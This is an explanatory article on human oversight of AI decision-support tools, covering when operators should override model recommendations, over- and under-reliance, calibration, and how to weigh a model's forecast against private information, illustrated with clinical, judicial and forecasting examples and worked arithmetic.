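# Human oversight of AI decision support: when to override a model and how interface design helps

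## What does overseeing a model's advice involve?

An AI decision support system gives a prediction, score or recommendation to a person, called the operator, who makes the final decision. The operator may be a doctor, judge, warehouse planner, emergency dispatcher or military officer. Human oversight means that the operator reviews the model's output and decides what to do about it. An override is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation.

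Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, faced such a decision when an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure arrived in the emergency department. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the hospital's protocol required giving flagged patients intravenous fluids immediately. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not working properly, so a large dose of fluid could end up in her lungs. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument intervened and chose a treatment that avoided the large dose. This is Hart's account, as the hospital would not comment on the case, and nobody can know what effect the fluid would have had.

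The alert may well have been correct, since a dialysis patient can have sepsis too. Hart objected to the treatment the protocol called for in response. If the model had no data on the woman's kidneys, the catheter was also private information, meaning a relevant fact that the operator knows but that is missing from the model's inputs. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that such facts are common in medicine because the models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out how a patient walks or answers questions.

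*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It has two parts, monitoring and intervening. To monitor well, a person needs to have access to the relevant cues, notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the person needs the skill, willingness and authority to act, and there must be an action that would help in the time available. By this account, Hart monitored well but did not have enough authority to intervene alone, since his objection took effect only when a physician backed it.

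### Advice, automation and monitoring

*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same tool, DocBot, to draw up treatment plans. One hospital carries out the plans automatically. The other uses DocBot as decision support, with doctors reviewing each plan and changing it if they see fit.

A scale of "levels of automation" on the aviation safety site SKYbrary starts at level 1, where the computer offers no help. At level 4 the computer recommends one way to do the task, and at level 5 it carries out the recommendation if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, and at level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. The step from level 5 to level 6 is the important one, because a distracted operator who does nothing then lets the action through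 instead of holding it up. SKYbrary places the decision tools that were beginning to reach air traffic controllers at levels 2 to 5.

The formal level does not determine how much freedom the operator has in practice. The sepsis flag in Henderson was officially advice, but the protocol and the charge nurse made it close to an order.

Operators also differ in how many cases they review. A radiologist may read every scan alongside the model's markings and decide each case, while a clinical safety officer watches the model's error trends instead of deciding cases and steps in only when something looks wrong. In 2019 a European Commission expert group called these arrangements "human-in-the-loop", where a person can intervene in every decision cycle, and "human-on-the-loop", where people help design the system and then monitor it in operation. The law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission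 Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, notes that intervening in every cycle is often impossible and not always desirable.

An operator who decides every case can examine the evidence and form a view of it, while someone who only monitors depends on what the logs and dashboards show. One person can hold both roles. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who corrects a wrong output for one patient and also reports the pattern of errors to the people who maintain the system.

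### How a single decision can go wrong

The outcome of a case depends on whether the operator's first view, the advice and the final decision were each right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) sets out all eight combinations. The table gives the most common label for each, which depends only on whether the advice and the final decision were right.

| First view | Advice | Final decision | Label | What happened |
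|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | The operator and the model agreed |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | The operator dropped a right view that the advice supported |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | The operator kept a right view against wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | The operator gave up a right view after wrong advice |
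| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | The advice corrected the operator |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | The operator stayed wrong despite right advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | The operator found the right answer despite the advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | The operator and the model were both wrong |

Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

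Researchers disagree about the rows in which the first view and the advice coincide. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, leave them out, because nobody can tell whether the operator relied on the model or simply thought the same. They use two fractions that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the first view was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the operator switched to the advice.
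- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the first view was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the operator kept the first view.

Both fractions equal 1 for an ideal operator. Someone who always follows the model scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. The method discards cases in which the operator and the model were both wrong. Some of these matter, because an operator with a doubtful first view may stop checking once the model confirms it. The method also needs a record of what the operator thought before seeing the advice. Experimenters can ask for one, but ordinary work seldom produces it. Hart, for example, examined his patient after the flag had appeared, so we can't know what he would have done without it.

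Over-reliance and under-reliance are outcomes, while automation bias is a tendency that can lead to over-reliance. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, use the standard definition, in which a person lets automated cues replace a careful search of the evidence. The person may never search, or may look at contrary evidence and discount it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* uses a related term, automation complacency, for people who miss a system's errors because the system has usually been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over.

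It is risky to infer from an outcome that an operator tends to rely too much on a tool. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues object that words such as "over-reliance" and "complacency" blame the operator before anyone has looked for the cause. An overloaded operator may know that a tool is imperfect and still rely on it to keep attention free for other work. More training would do little for that person, but a lighter workload might help.

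Algorithm aversion is a tendency in the other direction. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) for people's reluctance to use a forecasting formula even when it is more accurate than the human alternative. They tied this reluctance to seeing the formula make mistakes. In their example, a driver who leaves the usual route and loses 20 minutes shrugs it off, but would lose confidence in a satnav that made the same error. Later authors often use the term more loosely. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) applies it to any resistance to relying on algorithms that outperform people, whether or not the person has seen one fail. The paper also describes the opposite, algorithm appreciation, where people follow advice more readily because it comes from an algorithm.

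### Errors of omission and commission

Many systems only raise an alert when they detect a problem. The absence of an alert then serves as advice that all is well, and an operator can be wrong to follow it. *Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong directive from the aid without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

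Skitka's simulated flight task separates omission errors from commission errors. Participants tracked a target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and an automated aid prompted them when a gauge entered its red zone. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always accurate but the aid was not always accurate. On some trials a gauge entered the red zone without a prompt, and participants who did nothing made an omission error. On others the aid called for an action that the instruments contradicted, and participants who followed it made a commission error.

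The same two types of error occur in drug prescribing. A doctor makes an error of omission by ordering a harmful combination because no warning appeared, and an error of commission by withholding a safe medicine because of a false warning.

Omissions are harder to guard against, because there is nothing on the screen to question. Alberdi and colleagues describe several ways an alerting tool might cause them, taking as their example software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast cancer screening. Someone reading a mammogram may search the unmarked areas less thoroughly, or may begin to demand stronger signs of cancer before acting on a feature the software left unmarked. False marks can also do harm, since dismissing each one takes time the reader could have spent searching. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because a more sensitive tool marks more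 cancers but usually produces more false marks too.

### Why agreement does not show good oversight

Organisations can easily count how often operators accept a model's advice, but the count reveals little about how well operators judge that advice. In-Mind supposes that DocBot, a model that advises doctors, is right in 90% of cases and doctors alone in 80%. In 100 such cases with two possible answers each, a doctor who approves everything gets 90 right and over-relies on DocBot in the ten it gets wrong. Two colleagues each override ten recommendations, so both agree with DocBot 90% of the time. If one overrides exactly the ten errors, that doctor gets all 100 cases right, but if the other overrides ten correct recommendations, that doctor gets only 80 right.

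A flawless operator in this example would agree with DocBot exactly as often as DocBot is right. If DocBot is accurate, one would therefore expect high agreement whether operators review its recommendations carefully or simply accept them all. Counting overrides has the same problem. To tell careful review from rubber-stamping, an organisation has to find out which recommendations were wrong and what operators did with them.

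Empty approval can also cause harm. As In-Mind points out, a doctor's signature does not make DocBot's diagnosis more accurate, but it may lead patients to trust the diagnosis more.

### Calibration and unfamiliar cases

To override a model in the right cases, an operator needs some sign of where it is weak. Many models attach a probability to their output, but this is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 70% risk turn out to have the condition. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would also be well calibrated, but it would not help a doctor tell one patient from another. Von Felten and colleagues use the word differently when they write of calibrating reliance, by which they mean matching one's use of a model to how well it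 performs.

Calibration can also fail on an out-of-distribution case, one unlike the model's training data. A usually reliable system may still give confident answers on such a case. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* illustrates the danger with an example in which a model wrongly rates a patient's risk of cancer as low, and a busy clinician sees no reason to doubt it and stops considering other diagnoses.

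### Two standards of success

One standard for an operator working with a model is that the pair must beat the model alone. Another is that the pair must never do worse than the operator would have done unaided. If *h* is the accuracy of the unaided operator, *m* that of the model and *p* that of the pair, augmentation means that the pair does better than the operator alone (*p* > *h*), and synergy means that it does better than the better of the two alone (*p* > max(*h*, *m*)).

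With the DocBot figures, *h* is 80% and *m* is 90%. A pair that reaches 85% shows augmentation and beats the unaided doctor, yet the hospital would have made fewer errors by running DocBot alone. If the doctor approves everything DocBot recommends, the pair reaches 90% and also passes the second standard, although the doctor contributes nothing. If the figures are swapped, so that the doctor is right in 90% of cases and the model in 80%, a pair at 85% beats the model but does worse than the doctor alone. Each standard can therefore miss a failure that the other would catch, depending on whether the doctor or the model is more accurate.

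Which comparison matters more depends on the realistic alternative to having doctors review DocBot's advice. If a hospital could let DocBot work alone, gains in accuracy can justify the cost of the review only if the doctors improve on DocBot's results. If it can't, for instance because the law requires human oversight, the comparison with the unaided doctor matters more.

Gaube and colleagues describe three forms of effective oversight, from least to most demanding: handover, error detection and synergy. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person finds faulty outputs and decides whether to override them. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is a broader test than accuracy. A person and a model together could make slightly more errors than the model alone and still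 be preferable if they avoided the gravest ones.

The second standard can also be read strictly or loosely, because a pair can match the unaided person on average and still do worse on particular cases. The designers of the mammography software intended the strict version. Alberdi and colleagues explain that the tool was supposed to help readers avoid missing a cancer and never cause them to miss one. To prevent misses caused by the software, the procedure did not allow readers to reverse a decision to recall a woman for further tests if they had made it before seeing the software's marks. This rule protects recalls already decided on, but it does not stop false marks from causing unnecessary ones.

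## When is it right to override a model?

In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a sociologist with a formula that uses facts such as age and occupation to predict whether people will go to the cinema on a particular night. The formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going on Friday, but the sociologist then learns that the professor is in a hip cast after breaking a thigh bone. It would be absurd to stick to the 84%. Supporters of statistical prediction came to call this "the broken leg case" (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). It is a clear argument for letting a person overrule a model, because the person may have decisive information that the model lacks.

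The example comes from a book in which Meehl compared clinical prediction, where a professional thinks over the evidence, with statistical prediction, where a fixed rule combines it. He found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly they were selected. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the clinical ones or more accurate. Excerpts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* show that he was cautious about this result because nearly all the studies concerned success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis.

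By 1996 Grove and Meehl had 136 studies on a much wider range of subjects. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the clinician was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had information the clinicians lacked. The clinicians were therefore well placed to spot broken legs (unusual facts that the formula doesn't take into account), yet they seldom did better overall.

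### Private information and noise

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in criminal courts, set out a framework that helps to explain this. A model predicts an outcome Y, such as rearrest, from recorded facts X, such as age, charges and criminal history. A judge can use X too, but also has private information U, such as a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo. The judge's prediction also contains noise, ε, which comes from tiredness or from striking details that have little to do with the outcome. In symbols:

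- model's prediction = f(X)
- person's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

The functions f and g differ because a person and a model can draw different conclusions from the same facts.

Noise can come from events unrelated to the case. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which judges gave juveniles longer sentences after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team.

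Alur and colleagues also show that a person can have valuable private information and still predict worse than a model. In their example, the outcome is the sum of X, U and chance. The model uses the precise value of X. The expert has both X and U but registers only whether each is above or below zero, then adds some noise. For some distributions, the model's errors are much smaller on average, even though the expert's guess contains information about U that no model could extract from X. An operator's average record against a model therefore doesn't determine whether to override it in a particular case, which depends on whether the operator's private information in that case outweighs the noise.

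### When the operator and the model disagree

Suppose a model is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, an operator is right in 80%, and their errors are independent, so the operator is no more likely to be wrong on a case the model gets wrong than on any other. In 100 cases, they are both right in 72 and both wrong in 2, which leaves 26 disagreements. The model is right in 18 of these (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), or 69%, and the operator in 8 (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). An operator who overrode the model at every disagreement would replace 18 right answers with wrong ones to correct 8 errors, and accuracy would fall from 90% to the operator's own 80%.

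The 69% is an average, and an operator may have reason to be more confident than usual in a particular case. If the operator's and the model's errors are independent, we can compare their odds of being right. A model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. If the operator is right 95% of the time in such cases, the operator's odds are 19 to 1, and the operator will be right in 19/(19 + 9) = 68% of disagreements. An operator should override only when their justified confidence in the case exceeds the model's. Confidence is justified only if it is well calibrated, and few operators have checked whether theirs is.

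The assumption of independent errors favors the operator. If the operator and the model tend to fail on the same difficult cases, the operator corrects fewer of the model's errors. With the model still at 90% accuracy and the operator at 80%, but with both wrong in 6% of cases instead of 2%, the model is right in 78% of disagreements. If the model were right 97% of the time and errors were independent, the same operator would be wrong in 89% of disagreements. A habit of overriding that worked with an older model can therefore do harm after an upgrade.

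### When a new fact changes the risk

Many decisions depend on a probability and on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a model gives a patient a 4% risk of a serious condition, and missing a case is nine times as bad as treating someone who doesn't have it. If *p* is the risk, the expected cost of doing nothing is 9*p* and the expected cost of acting is 1 − *p*. Acting is better when 9*p* is larger than 1 − *p*, which happens when *p* is above 10%. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, give the general rule:

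action threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

At a risk of 4%, the right advice is not to treat. The doctor then notices a sign that is missing from the model's inputs and is five times as common in patients with the condition as in patients without it, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 5. To update the risk, the doctor converts 4% into odds (4/96, or about 0.042), multiplies by 5 to get 0.208, and converts the result back into a risk of 0.208/1.208, or about 17%. This is above the threshold, so the doctor should override the model.

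The calculation would be wrong if the model had already used the sign. The 4% would then include the fivefold increase in the odds, up from a risk of about 0.8% without the sign. A doctor who multiplied the odds by five again would count the sign twice and treat a 4% risk as 17%.

Partial overlap is probably more common. The model's inputs may omit the sign but include a laboratory value that usually accompanies it. The doctor then needs the sign's likelihood ratio among patients with the same inputs, and that ratio may be well below five.

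| What the model already used | Remaining likelihood ratio | Risk after seeing the sign | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the sign | 5 | 17% | Treat |
| A recorded fact that partly reflects the sign | 2 | 8% | Do not treat |
| The sign itself | 1 | 4% | Do not treat |

In this example, the remaining ratio must exceed about 2.7 to change the decision. A weaker sign may be real and new but still not justify an override.

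A fact that the model lacks can also change how much harm an action would do, rather than the risk. For example, the nurse Adam Hart noticed that a patient had a catheter, which raised the expected harm from the standard treatment. The treatment therefore needed a stronger justification than it would for other patients.

### Whether a set of overrides pays off

Nobody can judge an operator's overrides from a single success. In yes-or-no decisions, each override either corrects an error or creates one. If *s* is the share of cases that operators override and *q* is the share of those overrides that correct an error, the gain is *sq* and the loss is *s*(1 − *q*), so:

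change in accuracy = *s* × (2*q* − 1)

Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and operators override it in 80. If 30 of the overrides correct an error, the other 50 replace a right answer with a wrong one. Here *s* is 0.08 and *q* is 0.375, so accuracy changes by 0.08 × (−0.25) = −0.02 and falls from 90% to 88%. The operators would have to be right in more than 40 of the 80 cases to improve on the model. Banning overrides would restore the 90% accuracy but leave the 30 errors uncorrected.

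Grove and Meehl use the same arithmetic to argue against people who invoke the broken leg too freely. The clinician and the formula are equally accurate when they agree, so if clinicians were right in most of their disagreements with the formula, they would be more accurate overall. In the 136 studies, they usually weren't.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose that all 80 overrides changed a "no" into a "yes", and that a missed case is again nine times as bad as a false alarm. The 30 corrections would then prevent 270 units of harm and the 50 mistakes would cause 50, so the overrides would reduce total harm even though they lowered accuracy. With this weighting, the harm prevented would equal the harm caused at *q* = 10%, which is also the action threshold. An organisation that reviews overrides therefore has to look at the direction of each one as well as the success rate.

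### Grounds for overriding

An operator can have good reason to depart from a recommendation on any of five grounds.

| Ground | Example | How an operator could recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | A patient has a catheter that the record does not mention | Check the fact against the model's list of inputs, and look for recorded facts that reflect it indirectly |
| Wrong inputs | A typing error turns an 80-year-old into an 8-year-old | Compare the values on the screen with the person, document or instrument they came from |
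| A case outside the model's scope | A clinic applies a model for adults to a child | Compare the case with the population and purpose in the model's documentation |
| A changed world | A bridge closes after the last update of a model that predicts delivery times | Look for a specific event after the training data end, or a run of recent errors in one direction |
| A goal the model does not share | A judge wants a sentence to deter others, while the model predicts only reoffending | Consider whether the override would still make sense if the prediction were certain to be right |

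Wrong inputs are usually the easiest to handle, because the operator can correct them and run the model again instead of guessing what it would have recommended. It is harder to establish that the operator has information the model lacks. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which emergency doctors use for patients with bleeding in the digestive tract, has nine inputs, so a doctor can quickly check whether it includes a particular fact. With a model that processes all of a patient's notes and images, the doctor may not be able to tell, which increases the risk of counting the same fact twice.

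Operators can easily exaggerate how unusual their own cases are. Some clinicians reject a formula because it was developed on other people's patients. Grove and Meehl reply that if the formula was 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies elsewhere, it could lose half of that lead in a new clinic and still be more accurate. They add that clinicians also learned their judgement on other patients, often in other places. This argument is strong when the patients are broadly similar and the formula is simple, but weaker when a complex model is applied to a kind of case that was absent from its training data, because nobody knows how much accuracy it will lose.

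People also object that a fixed model cannot keep up with a changing world. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) reply in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that analysts can update a model systematically as results come in, whereas clinicians seldom find out what became of the people they assessed. That is a good argument for updating models. When the bridge closes, though, a dispatcher has a sound reason to override the model, but only until someone updates it.

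An operator may override a model to pursue a different goal rather than to make a better prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges may weigh deterrence and retribution as well as the risk of reoffending. An override made for those reasons is not a forecasting error, although it may be counted as one when accuracy is measured. But an operator's own goals can also be a problem. McLaughlin and Spiess analyze a company whose algorithm advises managers on hiring, and they allow for the managers' goals to differ from the company's. A goal therefore justifies an override only if the operator's role includes pursuing it.

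### Testing whether experts add information

An organisation can test whether its experts have useful information that a model lacks, without asking them what it is. Suppose two patients have identical values on all of the model's inputs, and a doctor admits one and sends the other home. No model using only those inputs can tell them apart. If, over many such pairs, the admitted patients are sicker more often than chance would explain, the doctors must be using information beyond those inputs.

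For their test in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur and colleagues pair the cases with the most similar inputs, since exact matches are rare, and measure the error of the experts' actual judgements. They then toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two judgements, measure the error again, and repeat this many times. If the experts know nothing beyond the inputs, the swaps should make little difference. If the actual judgements have lower error than nearly all the shuffled versions, the experts are probably using information that the inputs lack.

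Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions to admit or discharge patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. They found strong evidence that the doctors used information beyond the nine inputs of the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors.

Finding out which patients benefit from the doctor's opinion is much harder. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) returned to the bleeding data on 3,617 patients. They sorted 2,893 of these patients into 669 groups with identical values on all nine inputs, but most groups had only a handful of patients. They then grouped the patients by total score instead. Within most of these groups, the doctors' decisions still helped to predict who would come to harm, including at scores just above and below 2, the recommended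 threshold for admission. The doctors therefore know more than the score contains. Some of what they know may be elsewhere in the electronic record, where a richer model could use it.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, take an approach between these two. They group cases that no model in a chosen family can usefully tell apart. A group S qualifies if, for every model f in the family, the model's prediction has almost no covariance with the outcome inside the group:

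|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α, where α is small

If an expert's judgement Ŷ still varies with the outcome Y inside the group, it contains information that the models' predictions lack. An analyst can then fit a simple equation that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement. Alur and colleagues prove that this equation's mean squared error is lower than that of any model in the family by at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α. If the covariance is zero, the equation gives the expert's judgement no weight.

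Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, comparing three radiologists with eight models from a public competition at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung. The majority vote of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Overall, the radiologists were about as accurate as the models. But in 148 cases (29.6%), all eight models gave a positive result, so their output could not distinguish between those patients. The radiologists did better in this group on the paper's correlation measure. One of them correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients whose lungs had not collapsed, but also wrongly cleared 16% of those whose lungs had.

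These percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. The radiologist therefore cleared 35 patients, 18 of them rightly and 17 wrongly. Overriding the models each time the radiologist cleared a patient would have raised the number of right answers from 106 to 107. The same policy would have produced one more right answer with one of the other two radiologists and nine fewer with the other. The first radiologist's opinion was still valuable as evidence, because 49% of the patients they cleared had a collapsed lung, compared with 79% of the rest. A hospital could use that difference to decide who needs another look, but the difference is a weak basis for replacing the models' answer.

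The radiologists in this experiment saw only the X-rays, so their advantage did not come from information the models lacked. They detected something in the images that the eight models tested had missed, and a newer model might detect it too. A panel of radiologists set the correct answers, and its members may share reading habits with the three radiologists being tested.

Alur and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a single well-defined outcome to predict and conditions that stay the same. It can therefore help show whether experts add information, but not whether they are right to override a model because conditions have changed or because they are pursuing another legitimate goal.

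### Why private information is easy to overrate

Almost any operator can find something about a case that the model doesn't take into account. Grove and Meehl explain why most overrides are nonetheless unlike the broken-leg example. A broken leg is easy to see, and everyone knows how it affects a person's plans for the evening. A parole officer who believes that a prisoner has sincerely changed may be wrong both about the sincerity and about how much sincerity reduces reoffending. People also tend to remember the errors they caught and forget the correct recommendations they overrode.

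Dawes and colleagues describe parole interviews in Pennsylvania in which the interviewers met the prisoners and also had their records. The interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to how the parolees behaved over the following year. The highest correlation was 0.06, while a formula using three facts from the record reached 0.22, which is still modest. Knowing the statistical prediction does not necessarily help people do better than the formula. In a study of 543 college freshmen that Meehl included in his book, counsellors who knew a formula's forecast of a student's grades tended to predict them slightly less well than the formula did, although the result was only borderline significant.

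Expertise can make people more tempted to override a model. Dawes and colleagues report an experiment in which people had to pick the winners of a baseball award. The researchers correctly told them that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they followed this rule less often.

A fact can also be true and relevant but less unusual than it looks. At the University of Oregon, Dawes found that a cut-off based on grades and test scores would eliminate 55% of the applicants the psychology department considered and rejected, without losing any it accepted. The following year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he secretly passed on some from below it who seemed to have particular strengths. None was rated highly enough to have a real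 chance of admission, because for each of them there was an applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength. Since the standard was the committee's own opinion, the episode doesn't show who would have done well as a student, but it does show why someone with a striking fact about one case should ask how many other cases have a similar one.

The evidence does not always favour models over human judgement. In one study that Dawes and colleagues cite, intensive care doctors who had examined their patients predicted outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The doctors may have noticed valid signs that the score left out. A later version, APACHE-III, did better than doctors at predicting who would survive to leave hospital.

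Grove and Meehl also concede that their arithmetic doesn't prove that genuine broken-leg overrides fail. In many disagreements, the clinician has no special fact and just weighs the same evidence less consistently than the formula. Bad overrides of this kind could hide a smaller number of good ones. In the example with 80 overrides, suppose 20 rested on a clear, decisive fact and 15 of those were right, while only 15 of the other 60 were. Making only those 20 overrides would raise accuracy from 90% to 91%, while making all 80 would lower it to 88%. Grove and Meehl therefore recommend a high threshold for overriding, though in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

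Dawes and colleagues would rather have clinicians use their insight to improve the model. If doctors believe that a certain sign matters, analysts can add it as an input and use the data to determine its weight. That works for signs that recur, but some facts are too rare to appear in the data, and Grove and Meehl accept that many different rare facts could together affect a sizable group of patients. When such a fact comes up, the operator has to judge how certain it is and how directly it affects the outcome. Few facts will be as certain and as directly relevant as a hip cast.

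## How do people combine a model's forecast with their own experience?

A yes-or-no recommendation leaves the operator two choices, but many models give a number, such as next month's demand for a product or the probability of a disease. The operator can then go part of the way towards it. Psychologists measure how far people go with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

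A warehouse planner expects to sell 100 units, sees a model's forecast of 140 and settles on 112. The planner has moved 12 units across a 40-unit gap, which gives the forecast a weight of 0.3. The weight is 0 if the planner ignores the forecast and 1 if the planner adopts it. Calculating the weight requires a record of the planner's initial estimate, and the weight is undefined when the forecast matches that estimate.

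### The best weight

The right weight depends on how large the person's and the model's errors usually are. Let σₕ be the standard deviation of the person's errors, σₘ that of the model's errors, and *w* the weight on the model. If both are right on average and their errors are independent, the variance of the combined error is:

(1 − *w*)²σₕ² + *w*²σₘ²

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

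best *w* = σₕ² / (σₕ² + σₘ²)

Suppose the standard deviation of the errors is 20 units for the planner and 10 for the model. The best weight on the model is 400/500 = 0.8, so the planner should have moved from 100 to 132 instead of 112. The combined forecast's error would then have a standard deviation of about 8.9, slightly better than the model alone. With the planner's weight of 0.3, it is about 14.3, which is better than the planner alone but much worse than the model.

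A person's errors and a model's are seldom independent. A planner and a model that both rely on last year's sales will both go wrong when last year was unusual. The table compares independent errors with errors correlated at 0.5.

| Weight on the model | Combined error, independent | Combined error, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (planner alone) | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 15.7 |
| 0.6 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
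| 0.8 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 1 (model alone) | 10.0 | 10.0 |

If the errors are independent, any weight on the model between 0.6 and 1 beats the model alone, so the planner doesn't have to choose the weight precisely. Averaging stops helping once the correlation between the errors reaches the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 10/20. At that correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the model is 1 and the planner's opinion adds nothing.

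The best weight to give the model's forecast also changes when the model's accuracy changes. If a new version cuts the standard deviation of the model's errors from 10 to 5, the best weight rises from 0.8 to 0.94, even if the model's errors are independent of the person's.

### Aversion and appreciation

Experiments on how much weight people give to algorithms appear to contradict each other. In the 2015 paper that introduced the term "algorithm aversion", Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast outcomes such as the success of MBA students from their admissions data. Some participants first saw how accurate a statistical model's forecasts had been. Participants then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

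That was an all-or-nothing choice. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts, in some cases by only a few points. This made them much more likely to choose the model, and they forecast more accurately as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control but not necessarily a lot. A tight limit caps the harm a bad adjustment can do, but it would also prevent someone from correcting the forecast for a broken leg.

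In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. Participants estimated quantities from pictures or forecast the popularity of songs, then received advice that the experimenters attributed to one source or the other. Logg and colleagues also cite experiments by Dijkstra in which people were more willing to accept an argument attributed to an "expert system" than the same argument attributed to a person, and this held even after they saw the system make errors.

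The studies made different comparisons, which explains much of the conflict between their findings. Logg and colleagues mainly compared an algorithm with other people, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who had watched an algorithm fail. The way people respond also matters, since someone who would refuse to hand over a decision entirely may still move part of the way towards the advice. Dijkstra's results are harder to reconcile with the others, because they show that seeing errors doesn't always stop people from relying on advice, at least when they are judging arguments and not forecasting for money.

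Neither tendency shows whether people give an algorithm the right weight. Someone who gives other people's advice a weight of 0.3 and an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 shows algorithm appreciation, but is still underusing the algorithm if the best weight is 0.8.

### The same weight for every case

A weight of 0.8 might be best on average but wrong for most individual products. Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100 for each of two products. The planner has no special information about the first, only a hunch that it will sell 120. The planner expects the second to sell 150 because a customer has just ordered 50 extra units, which could not have been in the model's data. Averaging the model's forecast with the planner's gives 110 for the first product and 125 for the second. It would be better to leave the first forecast at 100 and raise the second to 150.

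In an online experiment reported in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. They tended to give the algorithm's predictions the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information, a habit the paper calls naïve advice weighting. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something useful and not closely enough when they didn't, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

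In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced prediction error by 25% by telling participants which inputs the algorithm used, without explaining how it processed them. In a third, they reduced it by 34% by steering participants away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's forecast only to account for their private information. Both remedies should make people less likely to count a fact twice.

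A company can also ask its planners how far to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for their own forecasts. Suppose a planner knows about a new order that the algorithm doesn't account for. If the planner forecasts sales of 150, that number combines the effect of the order with the planner's reading of past sales, which the algorithm usually weighs more consistently. An adjustment such as "add 50 for the new order" includes only the effect of the order. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares the two methods and proves that, when people make random errors, asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions.

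### How radiologists use AI predictions

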